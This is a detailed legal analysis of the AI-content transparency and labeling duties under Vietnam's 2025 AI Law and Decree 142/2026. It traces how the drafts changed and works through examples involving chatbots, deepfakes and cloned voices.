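# Transparency and labeling of AI-generated content under Vietnam's AI Law

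## How labeling entered Vietnamese law, June to December 2025

Vietnam requires companies that supply AI systems, and organizations that use them professionally, to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to mark or label AI-generated content. These duties are meant to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person or a synthetic recording for a real one. Article 11 of the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), sets them out. The National Assembly, the country's legislature, passed the law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The Assembly had passed a more limited labeling rule in June 2025, which applied for two months before the AI Law replaced it.

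### The legal texts and the parties

A Vietnamese law usually sets out duties and leaves the details to lower-ranking legal texts. The Government fills in the details by decree; for labeling, this is Decree 142/2026/ND-CP (Decree 142), in force since 1 May 2026. The prime minister issues decisions on narrower matters, such as the list of high-risk AI systems that the AI Law calls for. A separate sanctioning decree sets the fines for breaches in a given field. Without one, the authorities cannot enforce fines, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) pointed out while the AI Law was still a draft. A labeling duty can therefore bind a company for some time before the authorities can fine it for a breach.

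The Ministry of Science and Technology (MoST) drafted the AI Law and leads its enforcement. Other ministries and the provincial People's Committees supervise AI in their own fields and territories.

Article 3 of the law, in the English text published by the government's news portal (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), defines roles by what a person or organization does with an AI system. A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes a model or system and directly controls its technical method, training data or parameters. A provider puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, regardless of who built it. A deployer uses a system under its control for professional, commercial or service purposes, but not for personal, non-commercial ones. A user interacts with the system directly or uses its output. If a bank rents a chatbot from a software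 company, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the customer typing a question is the user. If the bank puts its own brand on the chatbot, the definition appears to make it a provider as well. These roles matter because Article 11 places its duties only on providers and deployers.

### Article 44 of the Digital Technology Industry Law

The June 2025 rule was Article 44 of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15, which was mainly about developing the sector and had one chapter on AI. According to VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, the article had two requirements. An AI system that interacted directly with people had to notify them that they were dealing with AI, unless this was already obvious. Digital products on a list of AI-generated products had to carry marks that either humans or machines could recognize.

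Both requirements were modest. A mark that only software could detect would have satisfied the article, even on a video that viewers took for real. The marking duty covered only what was on the list, which the Minister of Science and Technology had to issue. According to VietNamNet, the article did not divide the duties between the company that supplies a system and the one that publishes its output.

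The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but Article 33 of the AI Law repealed its AI chapter from 1 March 2026. MoST's October drafts had set the AI Law's start at 1 January 2026, which would have made Article 44 lapse on the day it took effect. On 17 November 2025, National Assembly Chairman Tran Thanh Man told the Assembly's Standing Committee that the country still needed a comprehensive framework for AI, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the existing chapter offered only foundational principles, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*.

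### From the October drafts to Article 11

MoST drafted the AI Law quickly. The Government gave it the task in late August 2025, and the ministry published a draft a month later, with comments due by 20 October, the day the Assembly's session opened. The Ministry of Justice's appraisal, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 18 October, two days before the consultation closed.

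The plan included labeling from the start. Deputy Minister of Science and Technology Bui Hoang Phuong told a conference on 26 September that the draft required clear notification to users before they interact with AI systems. According to VietNamNet (2025), the deputy minister said this was because people find it increasingly hard to tell human-made content from AI-generated content.

During the consultation period, the 6 October draft of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) covered transparency and labeling in Article 11. The 10 October draft, published under the same title (2025), moved the subject to Article 12 and tightened the rules. The table compares both drafts with the enacted text to show how far the provisions changed.

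| Duty | Draft of 6 October | Draft of 10 October | AI Law, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (interaction notice) | Providers of medium- and high-risk systems design the system and supply tools so that deployers can notify users; exempt where AI use is obvious | Same, plus a technical log confirming the notice | Providers of every system that interacts directly with people; exempt where another law so provides |
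| Machine-readable sign of AI origin (technical marking) | Text, images, audio and video that AI made or substantially edited; no responsible party named | Same | Providers; AI-generated audio, images and video |
| Statement that potentially misleading content comes from AI (public notice) | No separate duty; the label had to be recognizable as well as machine-readable once content was widely published | Same | Deployers; text, audio, images and video that could mislead about events or persons; exempt where another law so provides |
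| Recognizable label on imitations of reality (visible label) | Providers; content imitating real people, things, places or events and likely to confuse; provenance must be traceable | Same, plus joint liability of provider and deployer | Deployers; audio, images and video imitating real people's looks or voices or recreating real events; adapted form for film, art and creative works |

The largest change concerns deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person or event. In October, the provider, meaning the company behind the tool, had to make them identifiable. By December, that duty had moved to the deployer, meaning whoever uses the tool professionally. There is a practical case for this change, because the maker of an image generator often cannot know whether a face belongs to a real person or where the picture will end up, and the organization publishing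 it usually can. But a private person who makes a deepfake for non-commercial reasons is not a deployer, so the visible-label duty does not apply to that person. A duty on the provider would have covered the same deepfake at its source. Under the enacted text, the provider only has to add a technical marking, which viewers cannot see.

The October drafts would have required a machine-readable label on AI-written text. The enacted marking duty leaves out text but not the other media, and Article 11 covers written content only when a deployer publishes something that could mislead people about events or persons. The text requirement may have been dropped because neither draft explained how to mark plain text so that the mark would survive copying and pasting.

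The enacted law is in some respects stricter on exemptions than the earlier texts. Article 44 and both October drafts waived the interaction notice where the use of AI was obvious. The drafts repeated this exception in their definition of a medium-risk system, one that could deceive, confuse or manipulate people who do not recognize the system or its output as AI. The AI Law omits the exception in both places. It also requires labels on deepfakes even if they are unlikely to confuse people, though it no longer covers imitations of things and places as such.

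The exemptions also changed. The drafts excluded internal testing and systems for scientific research, and did not count anyone who released open-source systems for non-commercial purposes as a provider. The enacted law excludes only AI activities dedicated to defense, security and cipher work, and its definition of a provider has no exception for open source. A volunteer group that releases a free image generator under its own name therefore appears to be a provider with a marking duty. Deployers must still label film, art and creative works, but in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. Neither draft had spelled out this concession, and the 6 October draft had only told the Government to define a "reasonable" range of exemptions.

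The enacted Article 11 omits almost everything that MoST added on 10 October, including the technical log, joint liability, and a clause that made compliance with the transparency rules one basis for deciding who was responsible after an incident or dispute. The log would have given inspectors proof that a chatbot had shown its notice. Joint liability would have let an injured person pursue both the toolmaker and the publisher if neither had taken reasonable technical measures. Both drafts also gave people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to ask for an explanation, which the enacted article omits. Article 14 instead requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to give the public a functional description of how the systems work.

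### Fraud, fines and the final vote

The version that Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung presented to the Assembly on 21 November was broader than the enacted law in one respect. It required labels on AI content that simulates real people or events and could pass as real, and also, VietNamNet reported, on AI-generated content used for communication, advertising, propaganda or public information. The second requirement would have covered an AI-drawn cartoon in a soap advertisement even if it deceived nobody. The enacted law has no such requirement, so an advertiser must provide a public notice or a visible label only if the content meets the conditions in the table.

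Deputies and officials spoke more about fraud than about advertising. The Government argued for the bill on the grounds that people can abuse deepfakes to spread disinformation, defame individuals and commit fraud, The Hanoi Times reported on 17 November. Four days later Nguyen Thanh Hai, who chairs the Assembly's Committee for Science, Technology and Environment, proposed banning the use of AI to create fake images and video clips for fraud or insult, according to Anh Huy's *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections*. Fraud also came up in the parallel debate on a new Cybersecurity Law, where deputy Le Thi Thanh Lam of Can Tho said on 7 November that scams personalized with AI were on the rise. She proposed a ban on using AI to impersonate faces and voices, according to VOVWORLD's *Lawmakers propose expanding list of prohibited acts in Cybersecurity Law*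 (2025). Neither The Hanoi Times nor Anh Huy gives the number of cases or the total losses, so their reports don't show how common such fraud was.

Labels do little to stop fraud, because swindlers have every reason to leave them off, so legislators addressed fraud through prohibitions. The November bill already banned systems of "unacceptable risk," including those built to deceive with simulated people or events. VNA's *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development* (2025) reports that Deputy Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga of Quang Tri objected that the bill's 36 articles still lacked provisions on prohibited acts. By 27 November the bill had an Article 7 on prohibited acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including measures regarding prohibited acts was introduced* (2025). The enacted Article 7 prohibits deceptive simulation that does serious harm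 and the removal or falsification of mandatory labels.

The proposed penalties changed more than once. According to Baker McKenzie, the first published draft tied fines for serious violations by large organizations to a percentage of the previous year's global revenue and left the level to the Government. The drafts of 6 and 10 October set no amounts in their penalty articles, but the November bill did. VietNamNet reported a ceiling of 2 billion dong (about $82,000 at VietNamNet's conversion) for organizations and 1 billion for individuals, with fines of up to 2% of the previous year's revenue in severe cases and up to 2% of global revenue for repeat offenders. The percentages mattered most to large firms, because 2% of a company's annual revenue exceeds the flat ceiling once that revenue passes 100 billion dong (roughly $4 million).

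The text put to the final vote no longer contained any of these figures. *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the state broadcaster VOV, says that 429 of the 434 deputies taking part voted in favor on 10 December. VOV's figure of 90.7% fits a share of the Assembly's whole membership, not of those voting. The minister told deputies that the text combined strict safeguards for high-risk systems, modeled on those of the EU and South Korea, with support for innovation similar to Japan's. The text also no longer included a proposed national AI committee, which left MoST as lead coordinator.

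*Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, gives no reason for the deletion of the percentages, and VOV's account of the minister's speech does not mention it. Nguyen Thanh Hai's committee had treated the bill as a framework law, with details to be added by decree, so the percentages may have been removed because fine levels are that kind of detail. Pressure from companies with large revenues would explain the deletion equally well. MLex describes compensation under the Civil Code as the replacement, but Article 29 also keeps administrative and criminal penalties and requires the Government to specify the administrative ones. The law therefore passed without setting fines for a missing notice or an unlabeled deepfake, which were left to a later sanctioning decree.

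## What the AI Law has required since March 2026

Article 11 of the AI Law sets four disclosure duties and a fifth duty to keep the disclosures in place. These duties already apply to new systems, but systems in operation before 1 March 2026 have a grace period.

### The duties in Article 11

| Duty | Who owes it | Media | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction notice, 11(1) | Provider | Any form of interaction | The system interacts directly with people |
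| Technical marking, 11(2) | Provider | Audio, images, video | An AI system generated the content |
| Public notice, 11(3) | Deployer | Text, audio, images, video | The deployer offers AI-generated or AI-edited content to the public, and it could mislead people about whether events or persons are authentic |
| Visible label, 11(4) | Deployer | Audio, images, video | AI-generated or AI-edited content imitates a real person's looks or voice, or recreates a real event |
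| Upkeep, 11(5) | Provider and deployer | Same as the underlying duty | The provider or deployer is still supplying the system, product or content |

The English and Vietnamese versions of the interaction notice requirement differ slightly. The English translation from VGP, which is for reference only, requires the system to be designed so that users "are informed" that they are dealing with AI. The Vietnamese text from the National Assembly of Vietnam requires the provider to design and operate the system so that users recognize this. A line deep in the terms of service might formally inform users, but few would recognize from it that they are dealing with AI. The Vietnamese wording also makes the provider responsible for the notice while the system is running.

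Providers must add a technical mark to AI-generated content even when it is unrealistic, such as a cartoon dragon. Clause 2 leaves the specification to the Government, which did not issue it until Decree 142, so for the first two months providers had to mark content without official guidance on how to do it. The clause mentions only AI-generated content, whereas the deployer's duties also cover AI-edited content. According to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the decree also requires marks on AI-modified media.

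The public notice is the only content duty that covers text. It applies when the content could mislead people about the authenticity of an event or a person, even if nobody has been misled. For example, a property developer must give notice if it publishes an AI-written report of a groundbreaking ceremony that never took place. An AI-written description of a rice cooker normally needs no notice, even if it exaggerates, because it is not about an event or a person.

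The visible label requirement in clause 4 has no such test. An obvious parody of a famous singer needs the label even if every viewer recognizes it as parody. Clause 4 also applies whether or not the deployer has offered the content to the public, and it lacks the exception for cases where another law provides otherwise. It applies only if the deployer made or edited the content in order to imitate a real person or recreate a real event, so an AI portrait that happens to resemble a stranger would seem to fall outside it. Clause 4 doesn't cover text either, so an invented quotation attributed to a real minister requires at most a public notice.

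A realistic deepfake on a company's public page triggers both of the deployer's duties. Article 11 does not specify whether one label can satisfy both. It probably can, since a label that viewers easily recognize also gives them clear notice.

The relaxed rule for film, art and creative works changes only the form of the visible label. A docudrama that could mislead viewers about a historical event still needs the ordinary public notice. The law does not define "creative" works, so an advertising agency could plausibly claim its commercials qualify.

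Clause 5 requires providers and deployers to maintain this information for as long as they supply the system or content. A broadcaster that labels a synthetic clip in the evening news but reuses it unlabeled in a trailer would breach this clause.

### AI content that needs no visible label

These rules do not require a visible label on all AI-generated content, but press coverage has often made them sound that broad. The headline of Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content* mentions no conditions. The summary in MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) also describes Decree 142 as requiring clear labeling of AI-generated content, without any condition.

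The law requires a label or notice for only some AI-generated content. A café that prints an AI-drawn poster of a coffee cup doesn't have to label it or give a notice. The provider of the image generator must mark the file, but the café's customers will never see that mark. An AI-written gardening newsletter needs no marking or label, and it needs a notice only if it could mislead readers about events or people. A company that publishes an AI video of a real mayor announcing free parking must label it, and must also give a public notice if viewers could believe it.

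The confusion is understandable, since technical marking applies to AI-generated audio, images and video generally, and "labeling" is a natural word for it. The November 2025 bill also came closer to what the headlines imply, because it proposed labels on AI content for advertising and public information. Tilleke & Gibbins distinguish technical traceability from notices to users.

### Risk class, notification and accountability

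Article 9 sorts AI systems by risk, and providers of generative systems usually have further duties as a result. High-risk systems could significantly damage life, health, legal rights, or public and national interests. Medium-risk systems could mislead or manipulate people who do not realize they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk. A fluent chatbot or a generator of lifelike video fits the medium-risk description well, although Decree 142 excludes some tools from this class, including certain office aids and creative applications.

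The decree also sets the order in which a provider checks the risk classes. According to Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a system is high-risk if it is on the prime minister's list, medium-risk if it is not on the list but meets the decree's own criteria, and low-risk otherwise. Providers classify systems, not models, so a language model counts only as a component of a particular product. The list of 46 high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026). From 1 May until then, apparently no system could be high-risk as the decree defines it.

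The safer course is to classify a chatbot as if it did not announce that it is a machine. Its provider might argue that a clear announcement makes the system low-risk rather than medium-risk, because users should not then mistake it for a person. But Article 15 requires providers and deployers of medium-risk systems to comply with Article 11, which would make little sense if compliance took a system out of the medium-risk class.

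Article 11 contains no risk threshold, and Tilleke & Gibbins treat its rules as applying to all AI systems. A provider of a low-risk system might still argue that it is exempt, because Articles 14 and 15 repeat the Article 11 duties for high-risk and medium-risk systems, but the paragraph on low-risk systems does not. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems clearly owe the Article 11 duties, in addition to stricter ones such as making sure that people can intervene in the system's operation.

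Under Article 10, the provider classifies its own system before putting it into use. For a medium-risk or high-risk system, it must also prepare a dossier and notify MoST of the result through a national AI portal. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the dossier covers:

- the system and its intended purpose
- where the provider expects it to be used and whom it affects
- its main input data
- its risk-management measures

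The notification is a self-declaration, and the portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation, so the provider does not have to wait for approval. VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026) reports that MoST also offers an optional electronic self-assessment tool. Under Article 10, providers who are uncertain about the class may ask MoST but do not have to, although the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia writes that they need to seek guidance from the authorities.

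Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June 2026 that the portal, the system's main piece of infrastructure, had not launched and that the authorities had announced no formal alternative, although the decree had transitional provisions. A company launching a medium-risk chatbot in May 2026 therefore had to notify MoST but had no announced channel for doing so.

Self-classification also gives providers a reason to classify their systems as low-risk, because a low-risk system needs neither a dossier nor a notification. If the authorities find a false declaration, they can order the provider to reclassify the system, demand more documents or suspend its use. But they monitor medium-risk systems through reports, sample checks or independent assessments, and check low-risk ones only after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it. A provider that wrongly classifies its chatbot as low-risk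 could therefore go unchecked until somebody complains.

Article 15 requires the provider of a medium-risk system to explain the system's purpose, main input data and safety measures to the authorities, and to describe in functional terms how it works. This duty applies during an inspection, or when there are signs of risk or an incident. The provider does not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms, parameters or trade secrets. The deployer must account for how it runs the system, controls risks and protects people's rights. Article 28 limits the provider's protection from disclosure by requiring organizations under inspection to supply logs and training data where inspectors need them to find the cause of a violation or incident.

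### Prohibited uses and the private user

Article 7 bans some uses of AI even when the system and its output are correctly labeled. One ban covers simulating real people or events to deceive or manipulate. It applies only if the deception is deliberate and systematic and seriously harms someone's legitimate rights or interests. It would probably cover an organized scam that uses cloned voices, but not a single cruel prank video, which is hardly systematic.

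The law bans using AI to create or spread falsified content that could seriously endanger national security, public order or social safety. The ban covers text and applies even if no damage occurs, so an AI-written false report of a dam failure could fall under it. The law does not define "falsified" or "social safety", which leaves the authorities considerable room to decide what is banned.

Article 7 also prohibits anyone from erasing or falsifying mandatory labels, warnings or information, and from concealing information they must legally disclose. This gives the technical marking some legal protection after the file leaves the provider's system. A broader ban on misusing AI systems to break the law or infringe other people's legitimate rights could apply to a single cruel prank.

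These bans matter most for people outside Article 11. A student who makes a video in which a real teacher appears to insult the class, and posts it for fun, is not a deployer and so does not have to give public notice or add a visible label, however convincing the video is. The student must still obey Article 7, and the general ban on misuse may apply if the video infringes the teacher's legitimate rights. If the video is misleading but harms nobody, the law appears to allow the student to post it unlabeled.

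Article 15(1)(d) requires users of medium-risk systems to comply with the rules on notification and labeling. The student is a user, so a broad reading of this provision would close the gap by requiring the student to label the video.

The wording does not support this reading very well. In both Vietnamese and English, the provision refers to labeling AI *systems*, whereas Article 11(4) concerns labeling content. The provision also requires users to comply with rules found elsewhere, and the labeling rules in Article 11 apply only to providers and deployers. If Article 15 extended those rules to every user, the exclusion of personal use from the definition of a deployer would lose much of its purpose. A narrower reading is that users must respect the notices and labels they encounter, for example by leaving them intact. The student may therefore post the video without adding a label, but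 may not remove the mark the video tool put in the file.

The boundary of personal use is also unclear. An influencer who earns advertising money from deepfakes is using AI commercially and is a deployer. The law gives no test for harder cases, such as a hobbyist who receives an occasional tip from viewers or a campaign group that posts for a political purpose without selling anything.

### A bank's chatbot

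Many companies will have to apply Article 11 to products they only partly control. For example, a Vietnamese bank might license a language model from a foreign company and build a customer-service chatbot on it. The bank is both provider and deployer, because the chatbot carries the bank's name and serves its customers, so it has both sets of duties. The foreign company is only the model's developer and has no duties under Article 11.

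The bank must ensure that customers recognize the chatbot as a machine. It must also classify the system and, if it is medium-risk, prepare the dossier and notify MoST before launch. The chatbot's written answers need no technical marking, but audio in a synthetic voice must be marked, and the bank may depend on the foreign company for the marking technology. If the voice imitates a real person, such as a well-known actor, the audio also needs a recognizable label. An answer to one customer is probably not content offered to the public, so the public notice would matter mainly when the bank publishes AI-generated material elsewhere.

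If the foreign company instead supplies a finished chatbot under its own brand, it becomes the provider and is responsible for the interaction notice, marking, classification and notification, since the law also covers foreign organizations taking part in AI activities in Vietnam. The bank is then only the deployer and may rely on the provider's classification. This is optional in the Vietnamese text, although VGP's translation says deployers must "inherit" the result. If the bank creates new or higher risks by connecting the chatbot to customer accounts, it must work with the provider to reclassify the system.

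Banking rules partly override this division of duties. Circular 53/2026 of the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, requires banks to tell customers when they are interacting with AI, according to Dân trí's *Giao dịch ngân hàng tự động bằng AI* (2026). A bank must therefore notify customers even when Article 11 requires its supplier to do so. Banks must also explain automated decisions and allow a person to review them after a complaint. This gives bank customers something close to the right to an explanation in the October 2025 drafts.

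The circular also classifies some banking AI as high-risk. VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026) reports that this includes systems that approve credit above a threshold or make payments automatically, and that banks must have tools to monitor them continuously. Dân trí's *AI tự động chuyển tiền trên 10 triệu đồng* (2026) reports that the threshold for automatic transfers by individual customers is 10 million dong (roughly $400) per transaction or 20 million dong a day. The rules took effect in mid-November 2026. A chatbot that transfers money on request could cross these thresholds with a single transfer, unlike one that only answers questions about opening hours. The bank would also have to check the prime minister's list, which determines what is high-risk under Decree 142.

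A foreign company that provides a chatbot classed as high-risk under the AI Law needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the chatbot is subject to mandatory certification, the company needs a commercial presence or an authorized representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins notes that Decree 142 does not clarify how the presence requirement applies to services supplied across borders.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

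A foreign company in this position may already be following similar rules in Europe. Article 50 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to disclose direct interaction with AI and to mark synthetic content, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. *EU chính thức áp dụng quy định gắn nhãn nội dung* (Phương Hoa, 2026) reports that the EU's labeling rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Vietnam's law had taken effect five months earlier.

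The main difference concerns text. The EU marking duty covers AI-generated text as well as audio, images and video. GenK's *EU chính thức áp dụng quy định gắn nhãn nội dung* (2026) also lists text among the content the European rules cover. The EU's Article 50 separately requires disclosure of AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Vietnam's Article 11 has no editorial exception, but it requires a notice only if the text could mislead people about events or persons. An accurate but unreviewed AI-written article about a new tax might therefore need disclosure in the EU but not in Vietnam.

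Vietnam is stricter on some other points. Article 11 has no exception to the interaction notice for obvious uses of AI, as the EU's Article 50 does. Nor does it limit labeling to content that would falsely appear authentic, as the EU's definition of a deepfake does. However, the EU definition also covers objects and places, which Vietnam's visible label does not cover as such. On all of these points, MoST's October 2025 drafts were closer to the EU text than the enacted law is.

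The EU Act also excludes personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer, so the student with the fake video of a teacher would not have to disclose the deepfake under Article 50 either.

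## The May 2026 decree on marking and labels

Article 18 of Decree 142 contains the detailed rules on marks and labels. The prime minister signed the decree on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it took effect the next day. MLex reported its release on 7 May, so the final rules were apparently in force for six days before companies could read them.

MoST asked for comments on a draft of the decree in early February. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, complained that the ministry had allowed only six days, including a weekend. The final decree gave deployers more freedom over where to put labels than the draft had, but it dropped or narrowed some exemptions.

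### Methods of technical marking

The draft's Article 18.1 required providers to use a watermark or an equivalent technical solution that was hard to remove or change with ordinary editing. Law firms describe the final rule differently. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) gives digital watermarks, fingerprints and equivalent solutions as examples, while Tilleke & Gibbins mention metadata, digital signatures and other ways of verifying where content came from. Both lists are open-ended, so a provider can probably choose any of these methods. Neither firm mentions the draft's condition that the mark resist ordinary editing. If the final decree kept that condition, metadata alone would probably not meet it.

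Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The best-known standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its signed records Content Credentials. An image generator that follows the standard attaches a record identifying the picture as AI-made. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record with a secret key linked to the company's certificate. Anyone with suitable software can later check the signature and recalculate the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, they show who signed the record and that the picture has not changed since. They do not show that the record is true, because a dishonest company can sign a false one. The standard also applies to content not made by AI, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials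 to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) covers both kinds.

Signed metadata survives when a file is simply copied but is often lost when the file is published. Many social networks and messaging apps recompress uploads and discard the metadata, and screenshots do not preserve it. An image without signed metadata may therefore be a real photograph or a synthetic image that has lost its metadata.

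A watermark is part of the picture or sound. The generator changes pixels or sound frequencies very slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can test for. A match is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or edited the content, although detectors sometimes make mistakes. Watermarks usually hold much less information than a signed record. Well-designed ones generally survive ordinary compression, resizing and re-uploading, but heavy editing weakens them, and a determined person can often remove them, for example by running the picture through another image generator. Outsiders need access to the detector to check for a watermark, and neither law firm mentions a duty to provide that access.

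Fingerprinting leaves the file unchanged and stores a compact description of how each output looks or sounds in the provider's database. To check a suspicious file, the provider calculates that file's description and looks for a close match. Compression barely affects the description, so re-uploaded files usually still match, but cropping or mirroring can prevent a match. A match proves only that the database contains something very similar, so its value depends on how carefully the provider recorded what AI had made. Fingerprinting alone may not satisfy Article 11, which requires marks on the content itself.

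A provider can combine these methods. If a social network strips the signed record from a picture, a watermark can still identify the picture and lead a checker to a stored copy of the record. None of the methods helps much when someone deletes the marking code and runs a freely available model on a private computer.

### Where and when labels must appear

The deployer's labels and notices must be clear, easy to understand and easy to recognize, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*. They must appear before or when people access the content, so a broadcaster cannot wait until the end of a news video to disclose that it is synthetic. The design must not hide the label or make it less noticeable, as pale gray letters on a white background would, but the label must not seriously obstruct the content.

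Deployers may put the label on the content, in its title, caption or description, on the platform's interface or in an audio announcement, or use other appropriate means. The draft's appendix, *Danh mục miễn trừ và quy cách gắn nhãn* (2026), set stricter rules for each medium. News needed a prominent label, easy to notice on a phone, on the picture or directly below the headline. Audio generally needed a spoken notice or a distinctive warning sound at the start. Still images needed either a watermark in the corner or a note in the description, with metadata where possible.

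The final rules are easier to follow, but they allow labels that can be separated from the content. A label in a caption is lost when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, while a label on the picture normally remains. The draft appendix also required labels to be accessible to people with disabilities, through means such as screen readers, subtitles or spoken notices. The magazine does not mention such a rule in the decree, although a label that a blind person cannot perceive is not "easy to recognize" for that person.

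For films, performances and creative works, the label may appear in the opening section, title sequence, end credits, description or accompanying materials. Allowing it in the end credits appears to relax the rule on timing as well as placement, because the audience will already have seen the film. Someone could watch a synthetic version of a real politician's speech and not learn until the credits that AI had made it.

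TechNode Global reported that the draft would also have required social networks to help users label content, but not to screen uploads unless there was a violation or the authorities formally asked. Vietnam Law Magazine's account of the final decree describes platforms only as places where deployers may display labels.

### Exemptions from labels and notices

Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* lists four exemptions: technical edits, text processing, internal use, and research and testing. *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Irie, Nguyen and Oikawa, 2026) places them in Article 18.4. The draft decree listed more exemptions.

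| Content | Draft | Decree 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to picture or sound quality | Exempt if the nature and main context stay the same | Exempt on much the same condition |
| Small cosmetic changes, such as skin smoothing or removing a minor background object | Exempt if a person remains recognizable | No separate exemption |
| Spelling and grammar correction, summaries, paraphrases and translations | Exempt if the basic content is not distorted | Exempt if the original meaning stays the same |
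| Films, art, games and entertainment that are clearly fictional | Exempt | No exemption, but more choice of where to put the label |
| Business use | Exempt for tools used between businesses or with employees, if they do not supply content directly to the public | Exempt for content used only inside an organization and not distributed publicly |
| Research and testing in a controlled environment | Exempt if not released to the public | Exempt if not released to the public |
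| Audio under 30 seconds in an interactive interface | Exempt after a spoken notice at the start of the session | No separate exemption |

The text exemption depends on accuracy. A website that publishes an AI summary of a minister's speech needs no notice if the summary keeps the speech's meaning. If the summary wrongly says the minister announced a tax cut, the exemption no longer applies, and the site must give notice because the text could mislead readers about an event. Somebody has to check the summary to know which rule applies. The exemption covers only text, so if the site plays a translation of the speech in a clone of the minister's voice, the audio needs a label even when every word is correct.

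Photo editing raises similar problems. Reducing noise in a photograph of a demonstration is a quality edit, but removing half the crowd changes the context. Removing a litter bin from the background was probably exempt under the draft, but under the decree a company would have to argue that this only improves the picture's quality.

It is less clear whether these exemptions also cover the provider's technical marking. Viet An Law describes them as exemptions for deployers, while Tilleke & Gibbins mentions them after describing both duties. Without an exemption from marking, the provider of an app that only sharpens photos might have to mark every one, since the decree extends marking to AI-edited content.

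The loss of the fiction exemption especially affects comedians and game studios. According to Vietnam Law Magazine, the visible label applies to imitations and re-creations that people could mistake for authentic content, which might exclude an obvious parody. Neither Viet An Law nor Irie and colleagues mention that condition, and Article 11(4) doesn't contain it. Labeling the parody is safer because the law outranks the decree.

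### An advertisement with a cloned voice

Advertisements often pass through several companies before the public sees them. For example, a recording studio might use an AI tool to clone a famous singer's voice for a shampoo advertisement. The studio sends the recording to an agency, which adds it to a video that the shampoo company publishes on its website.

The provider of the voice tool must mark the recording. If the provider uses only signed metadata, the mark will probably disappear when the agency mixes the voice with music and exports the video. A watermark in the voice is more likely to survive.

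Vietnam Law Magazine reports that when content is produced in several stages, those who create or edit it must supply the information needed for a label, and those who release it directly to the public must make the disclosure. The studio must therefore tell the agency that the voice is synthetic and whom it imitates. The agency must pass this on, along with details of any AI editing it did itself, such as adding a synthetic concert crowd. The shampoo company must then display the label, for example by putting "AI imitation of the singer's voice" beside the play button. A sentence in the website's terms of use would not be enough. The label would also not replace the singer's permission to use the voice.

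The rule gives each company a reason to keep written records. The publisher makes its disclosure "based on the information received," which suggests the shampoo company has a defense if the studio hid the use of AI. The magazine does not report whether a publisher must ask about AI or check the file for a technical mark. If neither is required, a careless publisher could avoid labeling by never asking.

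The decree is also in some tension with the AI Law. If the shampoo company only published a finished video and did not use an AI system, it could argue that it is not a deployer and that a decree cannot give it a duty the law places on someone else. An inspector who accepted that argument could still pursue the studio, which is clearly a deployer.

The answer is less certain if the agency buys space on a news site and supplies the video through its own advertising system. Both the agency and the site could then be said to release the advertisement to the public. The two can agree by contract which of them will add the label, but their agreement would not necessarily bind the authorities.

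### When the duties apply

Article 35 of the AI Law gives systems already operating before 1 March 2026 until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Newer systems get no grace period.

VCI Legal writes that the labeling duty applied as soon as the decree took effect, with no grace period. This is correct for new systems but hard to reconcile with Article 35 for older ones, because a decree cannot take away time that a law grants. Viet An Law also describes a transition period for older systems. The better view is that this period covers new content made with those systems, so an advertising agency using a voice tool that was already operating in 2025 has until March 2027 to start labeling. If Article 35 covered only the systems themselves, deployers would get no relief from Article 11, because all their duties under that article concern content.

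The agency may still prefer to label now, because labeling is much less trouble than a dispute over whether the tool is still the system that was operating before March 2026. AI companies update their products often, and a tool with a new model and new functions may no longer count as the same system.

Viet An Law reports that organizations relying on the transition period also had to submit a notice and a transition or compliance plan through MoST's AI portal within 60 days of the decree taking effect, although they did not need approval. The portal was still not open in early June, when less than four weeks remained. Viet An Law does not mention any loss of the grace period for companies that missed the deadline. Such a penalty would be hard to justify if the only channel for the notice was closed.

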